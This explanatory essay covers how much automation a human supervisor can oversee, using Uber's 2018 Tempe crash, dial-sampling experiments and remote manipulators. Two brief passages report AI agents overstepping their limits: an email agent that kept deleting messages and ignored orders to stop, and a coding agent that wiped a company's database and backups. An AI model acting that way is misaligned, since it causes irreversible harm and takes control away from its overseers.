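# Matching the level of automation to what a human supervisor can observe and correct

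## Levels of automation and the time a human supervisor needs

In human supervision of automation, a machine does a job while a person watches, ready to correct or stop it. Pilots supervise autopilots, operators supervise chemical plants, and drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. People also supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long chains of steps on a computer. The supervisor helps only if they can notice a fault, understand it and correct it before it causes harm. How much control to give the machine therefore depends partly on whether the supervisor has enough time to do this.

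On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 miles per hour along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel could brake or steer at any time, and her job was to take over if the software went wrong. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. When it registered that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only make the crash less severe. The full NTSB report explains that the design relied on the operator to take control at that point. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds. She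 looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck and killed the pedestrian.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause (she was streaming a television show) and also faulted Uber for weak oversight of its operators. An attentive driver would not have waited for the software and could probably have braked seconds earlier. But the design left almost no time for a driver who waited. The operator took about a second to turn the wheel after looking at the road, so even a warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have left only 0.2 seconds for the car to swerve.

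### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Engineers call the operator's side of this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines it by who closes the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring and acting. A computer runs that loop through its own sensors and motors, while a person sets the starting conditions, watches, and occasionally makes adjustments. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary.

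A simple example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing. In bigger systems, the supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns from the result. Small adjustments during monitoring take very little time, interventions and new instructions take longer, and the supervisor uses lessons to revise plans over long intervals. In the nuclear plants of the time, electronics triggered the control rods and the emergency coolant in an extreme abnormality, while people did the follow-up and handled milder failures entirely themselves.

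How much the machine does without a person is its level of automation. In 1978 many people still thought of a system as either automated or not. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, recalls in his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and William Verplank proposed a scale of levels to counter that idea. It appeared in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The original table ran to three pages, and most later writers print a condensed form along these lines:

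| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and announces it in plenty of time for the person to stop it |
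| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Up to level 5 the computer waits for the person, so a slow supervisor causes a delay, which may or may not be dangerous. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person objects in time. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all, and can only stop later actions or repair the damage.

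A single level of automation describes a task poorly, because a machine can do one part alone and leave another entirely to a person. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The Uber car automated all four in ordinary driving. In the last 1.2 seconds it was still sensing and tracking by itself, but the woman in the driver's seat was responsible for deciding to make an emergency stop and for carrying it out. The paper also changed level 6 of the scale to give the person a restricted time to object, where the 1978 wording had given plenty. Whether the person can actually use that veto depends on how much time is allowed.

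Cars have a scale of their own, from the standards body SAE International. It runs from 0 to 5, and three of its levels matter most for supervision:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver supervises the whole time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request.
- Level 4: the car drives itself under set conditions and can reach a safe state without a driver's help.

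Uber was developing a level 4 system, which would drive a mapped route entirely by itself, but during testing the operator had the duties of a level 2 driver.

### The time budget

None of these scales contains a clock. A simple sum can supply one. Let S be the sampling interval, the time between one look at the system and the next. Let U be the time the person needs to understand what they see, and I the time to intervene, including the time the correction takes to work. Let H be the time to harm, which runs from the start of the fault to damage that nobody can prevent any longer. Supervision can work only if

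S + U + I < H

This sum combines delays that have to be measured or estimated separately. It is not an empirical law and does not predict how people behave. S represents the worst case, in which a fault begins just after the supervisor looks away and goes unseen for a full interval until the next look. The sampling theorem covers how short S should be for a signal that keeps changing.

A valve filling a tank sticks open, and the tank will overflow in 20 minutes. The operator checks the level every 15 minutes, needs 3 minutes to work out what is wrong, and needs 4 more to close another valve. In the worst case, the valve sticks just after a check, and the operator stops the flow after 15 + 3 + 4 = 22 minutes, two minutes after the tank starts to overflow.

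The operator is too late whenever the valve sticks within two minutes of the last look. If the valve is equally likely to stick at any moment, this happens in two minutes out of every fifteen, or about 13% of such faults. These cases are not apparent from the averages, since the average wait for the next look is 7.5 minutes and the average total is 14.5, well under 20.

The sum also holds only if the operator can see the fault at the first check after it begins. If the level has to rise for three minutes before the gauge shows anything odd, the operator will miss a fault that begins just under three minutes before a check. They will find it at the next check, nearly 18 minutes after it began, which brings the total to almost 25 minutes. Observability, meaning how well a supervisor can tell from the display what the system is doing and where it is heading, therefore affects how long a fault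 stays hidden as well as how long it takes to diagnose.

There are several ways to make the numbers fit, and they are not equally good:

| Change to the tank | S + U + I (minutes) | H (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 + 3 + 4 = 22 | 20 | Overflow |
| Slow the inflow by a fifth | 15 + 3 + 4 = 22 | 25 | 3 minutes to spare |
| Look every 10 minutes | 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 | 20 | 3 minutes to spare |
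| Add an alarm that sounds 5 minutes after the fault | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 | 20 | 8 minutes to spare |
| Improve the display so that diagnosis takes 1 minute | 15 + 1 + 4 = 20 | 20 | No margin at all |
| Fit an automatic shut-off | No person in the sum | 20 | Depends on the shut-off |

The better display helps less than expected because most of the delay comes before the operator looks at anything. Even instant diagnosis would save the tank with only a minute to spare. With the automatic shut-off, the operator's response time no longer matters for this particular fault, but someone still has to check whether the shut-off works.

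The term that causes the failure differs between real cases. In Tempe it was mainly S. The supervisor looked away for five seconds and needed one more to react, but only 5.6 seconds passed between detection and impact. In a case from February 2026 it was I. The software developer Willison (2026) reposted the account of Summer Yue, who had told an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the program condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. She asked at 6:00 pm what was going on, and between 6:01 and 6:03 she sent three orders to stop. She was watching and understood the problem, but the orders she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to run to the computer.

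H can also be so short that the other terms hardly matter. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that an agent had wiped the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. By the founder's account, it took a single command. A supervisor who checks at intervals can't realistically catch a fault that takes nine seconds. The company could instead require approval before such a command runs, which is level 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, or keep a backup out of the agent's reach. The backup lengthens H because the loss isn't permanent while someone can still restore the data.

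### Bainbridge's ironies

So far S, U and I have been fixed numbers, which assumes that the operator stays the same whatever the machine is doing. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation changes the operator, mostly for the worse. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator must do these tasks when something has already gone wrong, and without the daily practice that manual control used to provide.

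She noted that an experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few actions, bringing the output smoothly to its target, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a novice when taking over. Worse, that operator cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. These problems lengthen both I and U.

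Operators also keep an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. A supervisor who has lost that picture, or the practice, is out of the loop and has to act on very little information in an emergency. The three minutes of diagnosis in the tank example suit a supervisor who has been following the tank, but one called from other work might need far longer.

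The sampling interval, S, is no more reliable. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy a number without taking it in. A log with an entry every 15 minutes is therefore weak evidence that S is 15 minutes. Bainbridge recommended alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the drift is beyond control, so that much of H has passed before the operator can see a problem. For this reason, she wanted automatic systems to fail in ways that are obvious to the operator.

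Her advice on emergencies depends on how much time the operator has. If a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shut-down is usable. If a failure takes only seconds and gives no warning, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. Where that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they can perform them without thinking. Simulators cannot include faults that nobody has imagined, so training also has to cover general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

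The paper was short, and Bainbridge reasoned mainly from industrial practice and a modest number of studies. Laboratory experiments have since measured how much being out of the loop harms performance. Some of the evidence she cited favors automation. In one cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot than without, and in another study pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency reported planning more deeply while the autopilot flew. Automation can give a supervisor time to think, provided that it keeps working and the supervisor is thinking about the right problem.

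### Choosing a level

A designer can know all ten levels and still not know which one to build, as critics of the scale have complained for years. Sheridan replies, in the same book, that the original paper was never meant to guide design. That is a fair defence of the 1978 report, which was written to show that there was something between manual and automatic, but it does not help the designer much.

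In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed that a designer pick a provisional level for each of the four stages and then check how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills. The designer would next consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. These are sensible things to consider, but the method depends on predicting how operators will respond. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people in complex control systems, doubt that such models can do this. Replying to David Kaber, a fellow researcher, they agreed that these models, which are based on theories of how people process information, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted research to move away from artificial laboratory tasks and towards the problems of real operating environments.

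The time budget is a cruder tool. It can't be used to choose a level either, but it can rule some out. Level 6 gives the person a chance to object, which is useful only if the warning lasts longer than S + U + I. Suppose the computer in charge of the tank announces that it will drain the contents in five minutes unless the operator cancels. An operator who checks every fifteen minutes will usually find the tank already empty, so in practice the system is working at level 7.

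## Dial-monitoring experiments: how often people look

The stuck valve in the tank example stayed stuck, so a look at any time in the next 13 minutes was soon enough (20 minutes to the overflow, less 7 for diagnosis and repair). Many readings rise and fall all the time, so what a supervisor sees depends on when they look. For these readings, the sampling theorem from communication engineering gives a minimum rate of looking. Since the 1950s, psychologists have recorded eye movements to find out whether people look that often.

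### The sampling theorem

Suppose a pointer swings smoothly from side to side once every 10 seconds, reaching ten marks either side of the centre. Plotted against time, its position is a sine wave with a frequency of 0.1 Hz. An operator looks at it every 11 seconds, starting as it passes the centre. Between looks the pointer completes one full swing and a tenth of the next, so each look finds it a little further along:

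| Time of look (seconds) | 0 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swings completed | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Position (marks from centre) | 0 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 0 |

The operator sees a gentle rise and fall and would conclude that the pointer takes 110 seconds to complete a swing, when it actually takes 10. Engineers call this aliasing. Reading the dial more carefully does not help, because every reading is already correct.

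The remedy is to look more than twice per swing, here more often than every 5 seconds. An observer who looks exactly every 5 seconds might see the pointer at the centre every time, so it would seem to stand still. Real signals contain many frequencies, the highest of which is the bandwidth, W. By the theorem, regular looks at a rate of at least 2W per second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal.

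If the observer also reads the pointer's speed at each look, W looks per second are enough. In the example, the first look would have shown the pointer moving at about 6 marks per second, too fast for a drift that takes 11 seconds to cover 6 marks.

The theorem is less useful to a supervisor than it seems, because reconstructing what happened between two looks requires the later look as well as the earlier one. The full curve is therefore available only afterwards, but a supervisor has to act at the time. Most supervisors also don't need the full curve, only to know whether a reading has gone past a limit.

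### Four dials and six dials

In 1954 the psychologist John Senders tested whether people look as often as the theorem requires. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe the set-up. Five students watched four dials whose pointers moved at random, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes. The rate at which they looked at each dial fell close to a straight line:

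looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

This is slightly more than the 2W that the theorem asks for, and it made the theory look very good. In the 1960s Senders ran further experiments with six dials, at 0.03, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48 Hz. Five high-school students took part after at least ten hours of practice. The pooled results again fell on a line, but a much flatter one:

looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

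The bandwidths in each set add up to 1.2 Hz, so either panel requires 2.4 looks per second. The six-dial formula gives 6 × 0.18 + 0.61 × 1.2, or about 1.8, so the students looked about a quarter less often than required overall. They looked at the fastest dial about half as often as required and at the slowest more than three times as often as required.

Part of the difference between the two lines probably comes from how Senders counted looks. If someone looks at a dial and then decides to check the same dial again, the film shows one long look. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, corrected for this by assuming that people choose the next dial at random, in proportion to bandwidth. The 0.48 Hz dial has 40% of the total bandwidth, so 40% of looks at it should be followed by a repeat look that the film can't show.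 Including these repeats raises the observed rate from 0.49 to 0.82 looks per second.

With this correction, their first six-dial experiment gives roughly 0.17 + 1.34W. The four-dial formula was probably corrected too, since it adds up to 3.1 looks per second, which is more than the report's estimated human maximum of about 2.5. The report bases that maximum on each look taking around 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement. A fair comparison is therefore probably 2.44 against 1.34, not 0.61.

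| Bandwidth (Hz) | Looks per second needed (2W) | Six-dial fit, as filmed | Six-dial fit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2.40 | 1.81 | 2.63 |

The correction removes the overall shortfall, but the students still watched the fastest dial too little and the slow ones too much if they read only a pointer's position at each look. If they could also read its speed, the fastest dial needed only 0.48 looks per second, which is almost exactly the rate recorded on film.

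Senders and colleagues thought forgetting explained much of the attention to slow dials. The sampling theorem allows about 17 seconds between looks at the slowest one. In that time a person reads the other dials many times and may forget where the slow pointer was, so they look again sooner, although it has hardly moved.

The team also suspected that their signals, built from sums of sine waves, were too predictable. They repeated the experiment with signals from a random noise generator, which the students complained were much harder. The share of time the students spent looking away from all the dials fell from about 5% to 0.5%. The two students whose films the team had analysed looked at the fastest dial, now 0.64 Hz, at a corrected rate of 1.16 times per second, compared with the 1.28 needed.

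During one student's recording, the fastest dial stopped working. She kept looking at it because she had learned to expect movement there. She looked 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 9 in the third, and did not stop until the tenth. As she looked at it less, she looked more at the other five dials, dividing the extra looks roughly equally among them.

These rates are averages, which limits their use in the time budget, where S is the longest gap between looks. A rate of 0.47 looks per second means a look about every two seconds on average, but individual gaps can be longer. Senders and colleagues calculated only averages because their model made no prediction about how much the gaps would vary.

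### The Delft replications

Senders could not record the pointers' positions and his students' gaze together, so he did not know where a pointer was when a student looked at it. Eisma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology recorded both. They showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six dials with the bandwidths Senders had used. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked, and the students pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line. The fitted slope rose from 0.61 in the first video to 0.68 in the last, very close to Senders's uncorrected figure.

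That agreement is a little hard to explain with the original theory. Senders had believed that people must learn the bandwidth of each dial through long practice, and his students had trained for ten hours or more. The Delft students practised for 20 seconds, on a single dial. They seem to have relied mainly on the pointers' position and speed at that moment. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, whether the pointer was heading for the line or away from it. When a slow dial moved quickly, it got about as much attention as a fast one.

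The slope also depended on the layout. It was 1.00 with the fastest dials in the middle of the panel and 0.44 with fast dials in the corners, which demanded the most eye movement. One intermediate layout gave 0.38. Students looked less at a fast dial when it was further away, and more at whatever was in the middle.

They caught only about half of the crossings, where a catch meant pressing a key within half a second before or after the crossing. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31%, even though they looked at it far more often than the theorem requires. At 0.2 looks per second, the average gap between looks is five seconds, so a crossing that has to be reported within half a second can easily be missed. The theorem's rate for that dial, one look every 17 seconds, would be far too low for this task.

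The students knew that a pointer was moving fast before they looked at it, presumably because they saw it from the corner of the eye. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested this explanation with 33 students and a display that followed their gaze. In half of the trials, the students could see only a circle slightly larger than one dial, centred on wherever they were looking.

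| | Full view | One dial visible at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of looks per second against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Crossings caught | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| False alarms per second | 0.117 | 0.059 |

Without side vision, the students hardly favoured the fast dials. They also stayed longer on each dial and pressed the key less often. This is strong evidence that much of the neat relation between bandwidth and looking comes from movement seen at the edge of vision. The students had little chance to learn which dials needed watching, because each trial lasted a minute and the dials changed places between videos, so the result does not show that people cannot learn this. Even so, attention shifted towards the faster dials during each trial in both conditions.

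Some control rooms put their operators in a similar position. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described a move from walls of instruments to computer screens on which operators call up the readings they want. Operators at these screens cannot notice a fluctuating needle across the room, so unless an alarm draws their attention to a reading, they have to remember to call it up.

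### How often one should look

Looking sooner at a pointer that is near its limit is sensible, and Senders and colleagues worked out how much sooner. Suppose the last look found a reading Y above its average, and the limit is L. The best guess for the reading some time later is ρY, where ρ is the correlation between the signal now and the signal then. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the look gets older. The uncertainty around that guess is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the signal's usual spread (its standard deviation). The next look is due when

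ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

where n sets how much risk the supervisor accepts. Take a signal whose correlation falls to 37% in ten seconds, a limit two standard deviations above the average, and a 1% chance that the reading is over the limit by the time of the next look (n = 2.33). The waiting times are then:

| Reading at the last look | Time until the next look is due |
|---|---|
| At its average | 6.7 seconds |
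| Halfway to the limit | 1.3 seconds |
| Three-quarters of the way | 0.3 seconds |

A person can therefore leave the same dial, with the same bandwidth, unchecked for almost seven seconds or for only three-tenths of a second. One look takes longer than that, so in the second case the person would keep watching.

This rule fixes the risk but leaves out the burden of looking, which at the least takes time from other work. Thomas Sheridan included that burden in a 1970 paper, *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, written before he drew up his ten levels of automation. Just after a look, the supervisor knows the state of the system and can set the controls to suit it. As that knowledge goes out of date, the settings fit less and less well. The best interval between looks balances this worsening fit against the burden of looking more often.

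Suppose a look costs 8 points, and being out of date costs 1 point per minute after one minute, 2 points per minute after two minutes, and so on. A supervisor who looks every T minutes pays 8/T per minute for looking and, on average, T/2 per minute for being out of date:

| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking | Cost of being out of date | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
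| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |

Looking every 4 minutes is best. In general, the best interval is √(2c/k), where c is the penalty for a look and k is how fast the penalty for being out of date grows. Because of the square root, c has to quadruple before the best interval doubles. The supervisor doesn't need to be precise, since looking twice or half as often as the optimum adds only a quarter to the total penalty.

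However, an interval with a low average penalty can still be unsafe. If the gauge were at the far end of the site and each look carried a penalty of 200 points, the calculated best interval would be 20 minutes, but the operator has to look at least every 13 minutes to prevent the tank from overflowing. The calculation includes a penalty for slightly outdated information but leaves out the harm from an overflow. A designer could include that harm if its size and probability were known. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the longest interval that the time budget allows as a maximum and use the calculation only to choose among shorter ones.

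Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with an optimum of this kind. Participants predicted a randomly wandering signal and chose how long to rely on each prediction before sampling again. Their score combined the average penalty for sampling with the average squared error. When the best interval was long, people tended to sample again too soon, much as Senders's students had with the slow dials. This mistake is fairly harmless when there is only one thing to watch, but when there are several, an unnecessary look at one delays a necessary look at another.

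The engineer Jaime Carbonell made that delay the centre of his model in 1966. As Eisma and colleagues explain it, the instruments wait in a queue for the supervisor's attention. Each carries a risk, equal to the chance that it has passed its limit multiplied by the severity of the consequences. The risk grows from the moment the supervisor looks away and drops to zero with the next look, so the best policy is to look at the instrument with the highest risk. Suppose one instrument's chance of being over its limit grows by 1 percentage point per second, with a severity of 100 points, and another's grows by 0.2 percentage points per second, with a severity of 1,000. If the supervisor last looked at the first four seconds ago and the second three seconds ago, the risks are 4 and 6 points. The supervisor should look at the second, even though it is less likely to be over its limit.

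The dial experiments could not reveal costs of this sort, because every dial mattered equally. Pilots' instruments differ in importance, and psychologists have disagreed about what pilots' glances at them mean. In 1950 Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who had filmed pilots' eyes during landings, took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that they had been measuring the instrument's bandwidth instead.

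Clement, Graham and Best (1967) went back to the cockpit films and estimated each instrument's bandwidth from the way the aircraft and pilot respond together. They found no single relation between bandwidth and how often pilots looked that held for all the instruments. In level flight, pilots looked at the artificial horizon, altimeter and compass at about three to four times the estimated bandwidth, but at the airspeed indicator at between one and two times. In one set of British landings, where the altimeter was the only guide to height, the pilot looked at it much more often. How often pilots look at an instrument evidently depends on their task as well as on the needle's movement.

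In *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (1969), Senders, Carbonell and Ward compared the queueing model with the eye movements of three military pilots in a flight simulator. Eisma and colleagues consider the model experimentally validated, but note that it has received little attention since.

A model called SEEV has been more popular. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed it to predict where pilots look, and researchers have since applied it to driving and medicine. The letters stand for four influences on the chance that someone looks at a particular place:

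- Salience: how much it stands out, for example by moving or flashing.
- Effort: how far the eyes or head have to travel, which makes a look less likely.
- Expectancy: how often the person expects something to happen there, which is roughly bandwidth.
- Value: how much it matters to see what happens there.

Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, but salience and effort may have nothing to do with whether a look is needed. Designers can help by adjusting these last two. Wickens and McCarley recommend making important displays stand out and placing fast-changing ones close together. The Delft results support both recommendations.

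The four influences are hard to separate in practice. Eisma and colleagues point out that a high-bandwidth dial also moves more and therefore stands out more, and that people may assume a busy dial is important. They used SEEV to organise their findings and did not test whether it is better than Carbonell's model at predicting looking.

### Looking without understanding

In Moray's account of supervisory control, a supervisor must take in information, interpret it, decide what to do, predict what will happen next and act. The dial experiments measured the first of these operations well but hardly measured the others.

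Looking at a dial and noticing a crossing turned out to be separate skills. In the four-dial experiment, the students' rates of looking stabilized after two or three hours of practice, but their detection of crossings kept improving for about 20 hours. A supervisor's eye movements can therefore look right long before the supervisor does the job well.

In another of the 1960s experiments, Senders and colleagues linked two of the six dials so that their signals had a correlation of 0.9. Only one of the five students noticed the link. The others kept reading both dials, and may have missed it because they never saw the two at the same time. In a real plant, a connection between two readings is often the best clue to what has gone wrong. The team expected pilots to do better, since the links between aircraft instruments have a physical meaning.

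People may not retain what they have just seen. In related work that Eisma and colleagues cite, participants could hardly remember the pointer angles immediately after a trial. They seemed to do the task automatically, without building a picture of the signals. That was enough for pressing a key, but Bainbridge's plant operators needed to know much more about the process, so they came in early to get a picture of it before taking over.

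The experiments also kept people busy. The Delft videos contained between 74 and 115 crossings in 90 seconds, or about one per second, and Senders's students worked in ten-minute stretches with breaks. Senders and colleagues meant their theory for an operator at full load and thought an underloaded one would be harder to analyse. Many supervisors of automation go for hours with nothing happening, and a driver's glances at the road or a night operator's checks may become less frequent in ways that dial studies of this kind would not reveal.

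A fault can also change how fast a reading varies. An engineer who measures the reading's bandwidth in normal running can work out how often to look at it under those conditions. If a pipe bursts, the pressure may change much faster than before, and the old rate of looking will be too slow.

Finally, the students' key presses did not affect the pointers. In a real system, corrections based on infrequent or outdated readings can widen the swings instead of settling them, as operators of remote manipulators have found.

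## Remote manipulators and Mars rovers: control when feedback is late

A remote manipulator is a mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance, usually while watching it through a camera. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use such arms on the Moon. Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth would see the effect of a command at least 2.6 seconds after sending it. Mars rover drivers often wait until the next day to see the effects of theirs.

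### Move and wait

At MIT, William Ferrell put an artificial delay between the operator's controls and the arm, and gave people simple and complex tasks. He reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) that most of them, without instruction, moved the arm, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and only then moved again. He called this strategy "move and wait".

Each of these movements is open-loop, which means that the operator gets no feedback until it is over. The delay adds one wait per movement, so roughly

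time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × delay

Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without a delay and consists of eight open-loop movements. With a delay of 3 seconds, the operator spends another 24 seconds waiting, and the task takes 44 seconds. With this calculation, Ferrell could accurately predict completion times from trials that had no delay.

Delay slows precise work most, because such work takes many small movements. In a later experiment, three people operated a more flexible arm through a 3.5-second delay created with video tape. Completion time again grew in proportion to the number of waits, and final positioning took a larger share of it than before.

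People adopt this strategy so readily that it can interfere with experiments. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, tested delays of up to 2.5 seconds on a path-following task. Participants began to move and pause in early trials, so the experimenters imposed a pace and a time limit to stop them. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) have since used a version of the strategy to stabilize remote driving of road vehicles.

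Move and wait works only if nothing important happens during the wait. If a block starts to slip from the arm's fingers, the operator on Earth sees it 1.3 seconds later, and the command to grip harder takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive, by which time the block has probably fallen.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote site to make limited decisions while a person on Earth supervised it. The operator might order the arm to grasp the block, and the computer would close the fingers, detect the contact and adjust the grip without waiting for Earth. This proposal was the beginning of supervisory control. Supervisory control saves time because the operator waits once per instruction rather than after every movement. If two instructions replace the eight movements in the example, the task takes about 26 seconds instead of 44.

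Early trials supported the idea. Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, built a system with three increasingly automatic levels and found that it helped both with a 3-second delay and without one. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation, also found that people preferred supervisory control to manual control and completed tasks faster with it. The benefit without a delay makes sense given what Whitney (1968) pointed out in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, that these arms were clumsy and gave the operator little feedback even at close range.

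### Corrections that make the error grow

Steering continuously from delayed images tends to go wrong, although it would save the operator the waiting. A short calculation shows why.

An arm is 10 cm to the left of its target. The operator looks every S seconds and, after each look, sets the arm moving towards the target at a speed proportional to the error. Let K be that speed in centimetres per second for each centimetre of error. The arm keeps the same speed until the next look, by which time it has covered KS times the error, so

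new error = (1 − KS) × old error

Suppose K = 0.5, so that the arm starts at 5 cm per second. If the operator looks every second, KS is 0.5 and the error halves each time. If they look every 3 seconds, the arm travels 15 cm and ends up 5 cm too far to the right. The next correction leaves it 2.5 cm too far to the left, and it gradually settles. If they look every 5 seconds, the arm travels 25 cm and overshoots by 15 cm, which is more than the original error of 10 cm. The next overshoot is 22.5 cm. The error dies out only if KS is below 2.

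Now suppose that the picture is one look old, so each correction rests on the previous look:

new error = latest error − KS × the error one look earlier

The limit on KS drops from 2 to 1. The table shows how the arm's error changes, in centimetres. Negative values are positions to the right of the target.

| Look | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current picture, KS = 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
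| Current picture, KS = 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.8 | 50.6 | −75.9 | 113.9 |
| Picture one look old, KS = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| Picture one look old, KS = 1.5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 |

With KS = 1.5, an operator with a current picture brings the arm to rest, while one with an old picture makes it swing wider and wider. At look 2 the arm is already 5 cm past the target, but the picture still shows it 10 cm short, so the operator moves it another 15 cm away from the target.

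Looking more often helps only a little when the delay is fixed, because the operator gets old pictures more often. With a 3-second delay, K has to stay below 0.33 if the operator looks every 3 seconds, and below 0.52 even if they never look away. The operator can correct more gently, which is slow, or stop the arm until the picture is current, as Ferrell's operators chose to do.

### Errors that grow without help

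The arm in the example stays where it is if nobody touches it, but a pole balanced on its end tips over, and the further it leans, the faster the lean grows. The data-rate theorem in control theory gives the least information a controller needs to handle errors that grow this way. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for systems with random disturbances to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter.

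Suppose an error doubles every 10 seconds, and the controller knows only that it lies within a 16 cm range. Ten seconds later, the range is 32 cm. The controller can push the whole range back towards the target, but narrowing it takes information. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is it in the left half?", cuts the range back to 16 cm. Two bits cut it to 8 cm.

One bit every 10 seconds is just enough for the controller to keep the range from growing. With less, the range grows without limit, however well the controller is designed. Reducing the error takes more than one bit per doubling time. If several errors grow independently, their minimum bit rates add, so a second error that doubles every 5 seconds would raise the total minimum from 0.1 to 0.3 bits per second.

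The theorem gets such a low figure by assuming a nearly perfect controller:

- The system is linear, and the controller knows exactly how fast each error grows.
- Every bit answers the most useful question and arrives intact.
- The controller remembers everything it has received and can push as hard as necessary.

Relaxing these assumptions makes the problem harder. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) considers a controller that doesn't know the growth rates exactly, so its predictions become uncertain faster. Over a noisy link, a high average data rate may not be enough. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that the link must also correct its mistakes quickly, because an error that the controller misreads keeps growing until the mistake is corrected.

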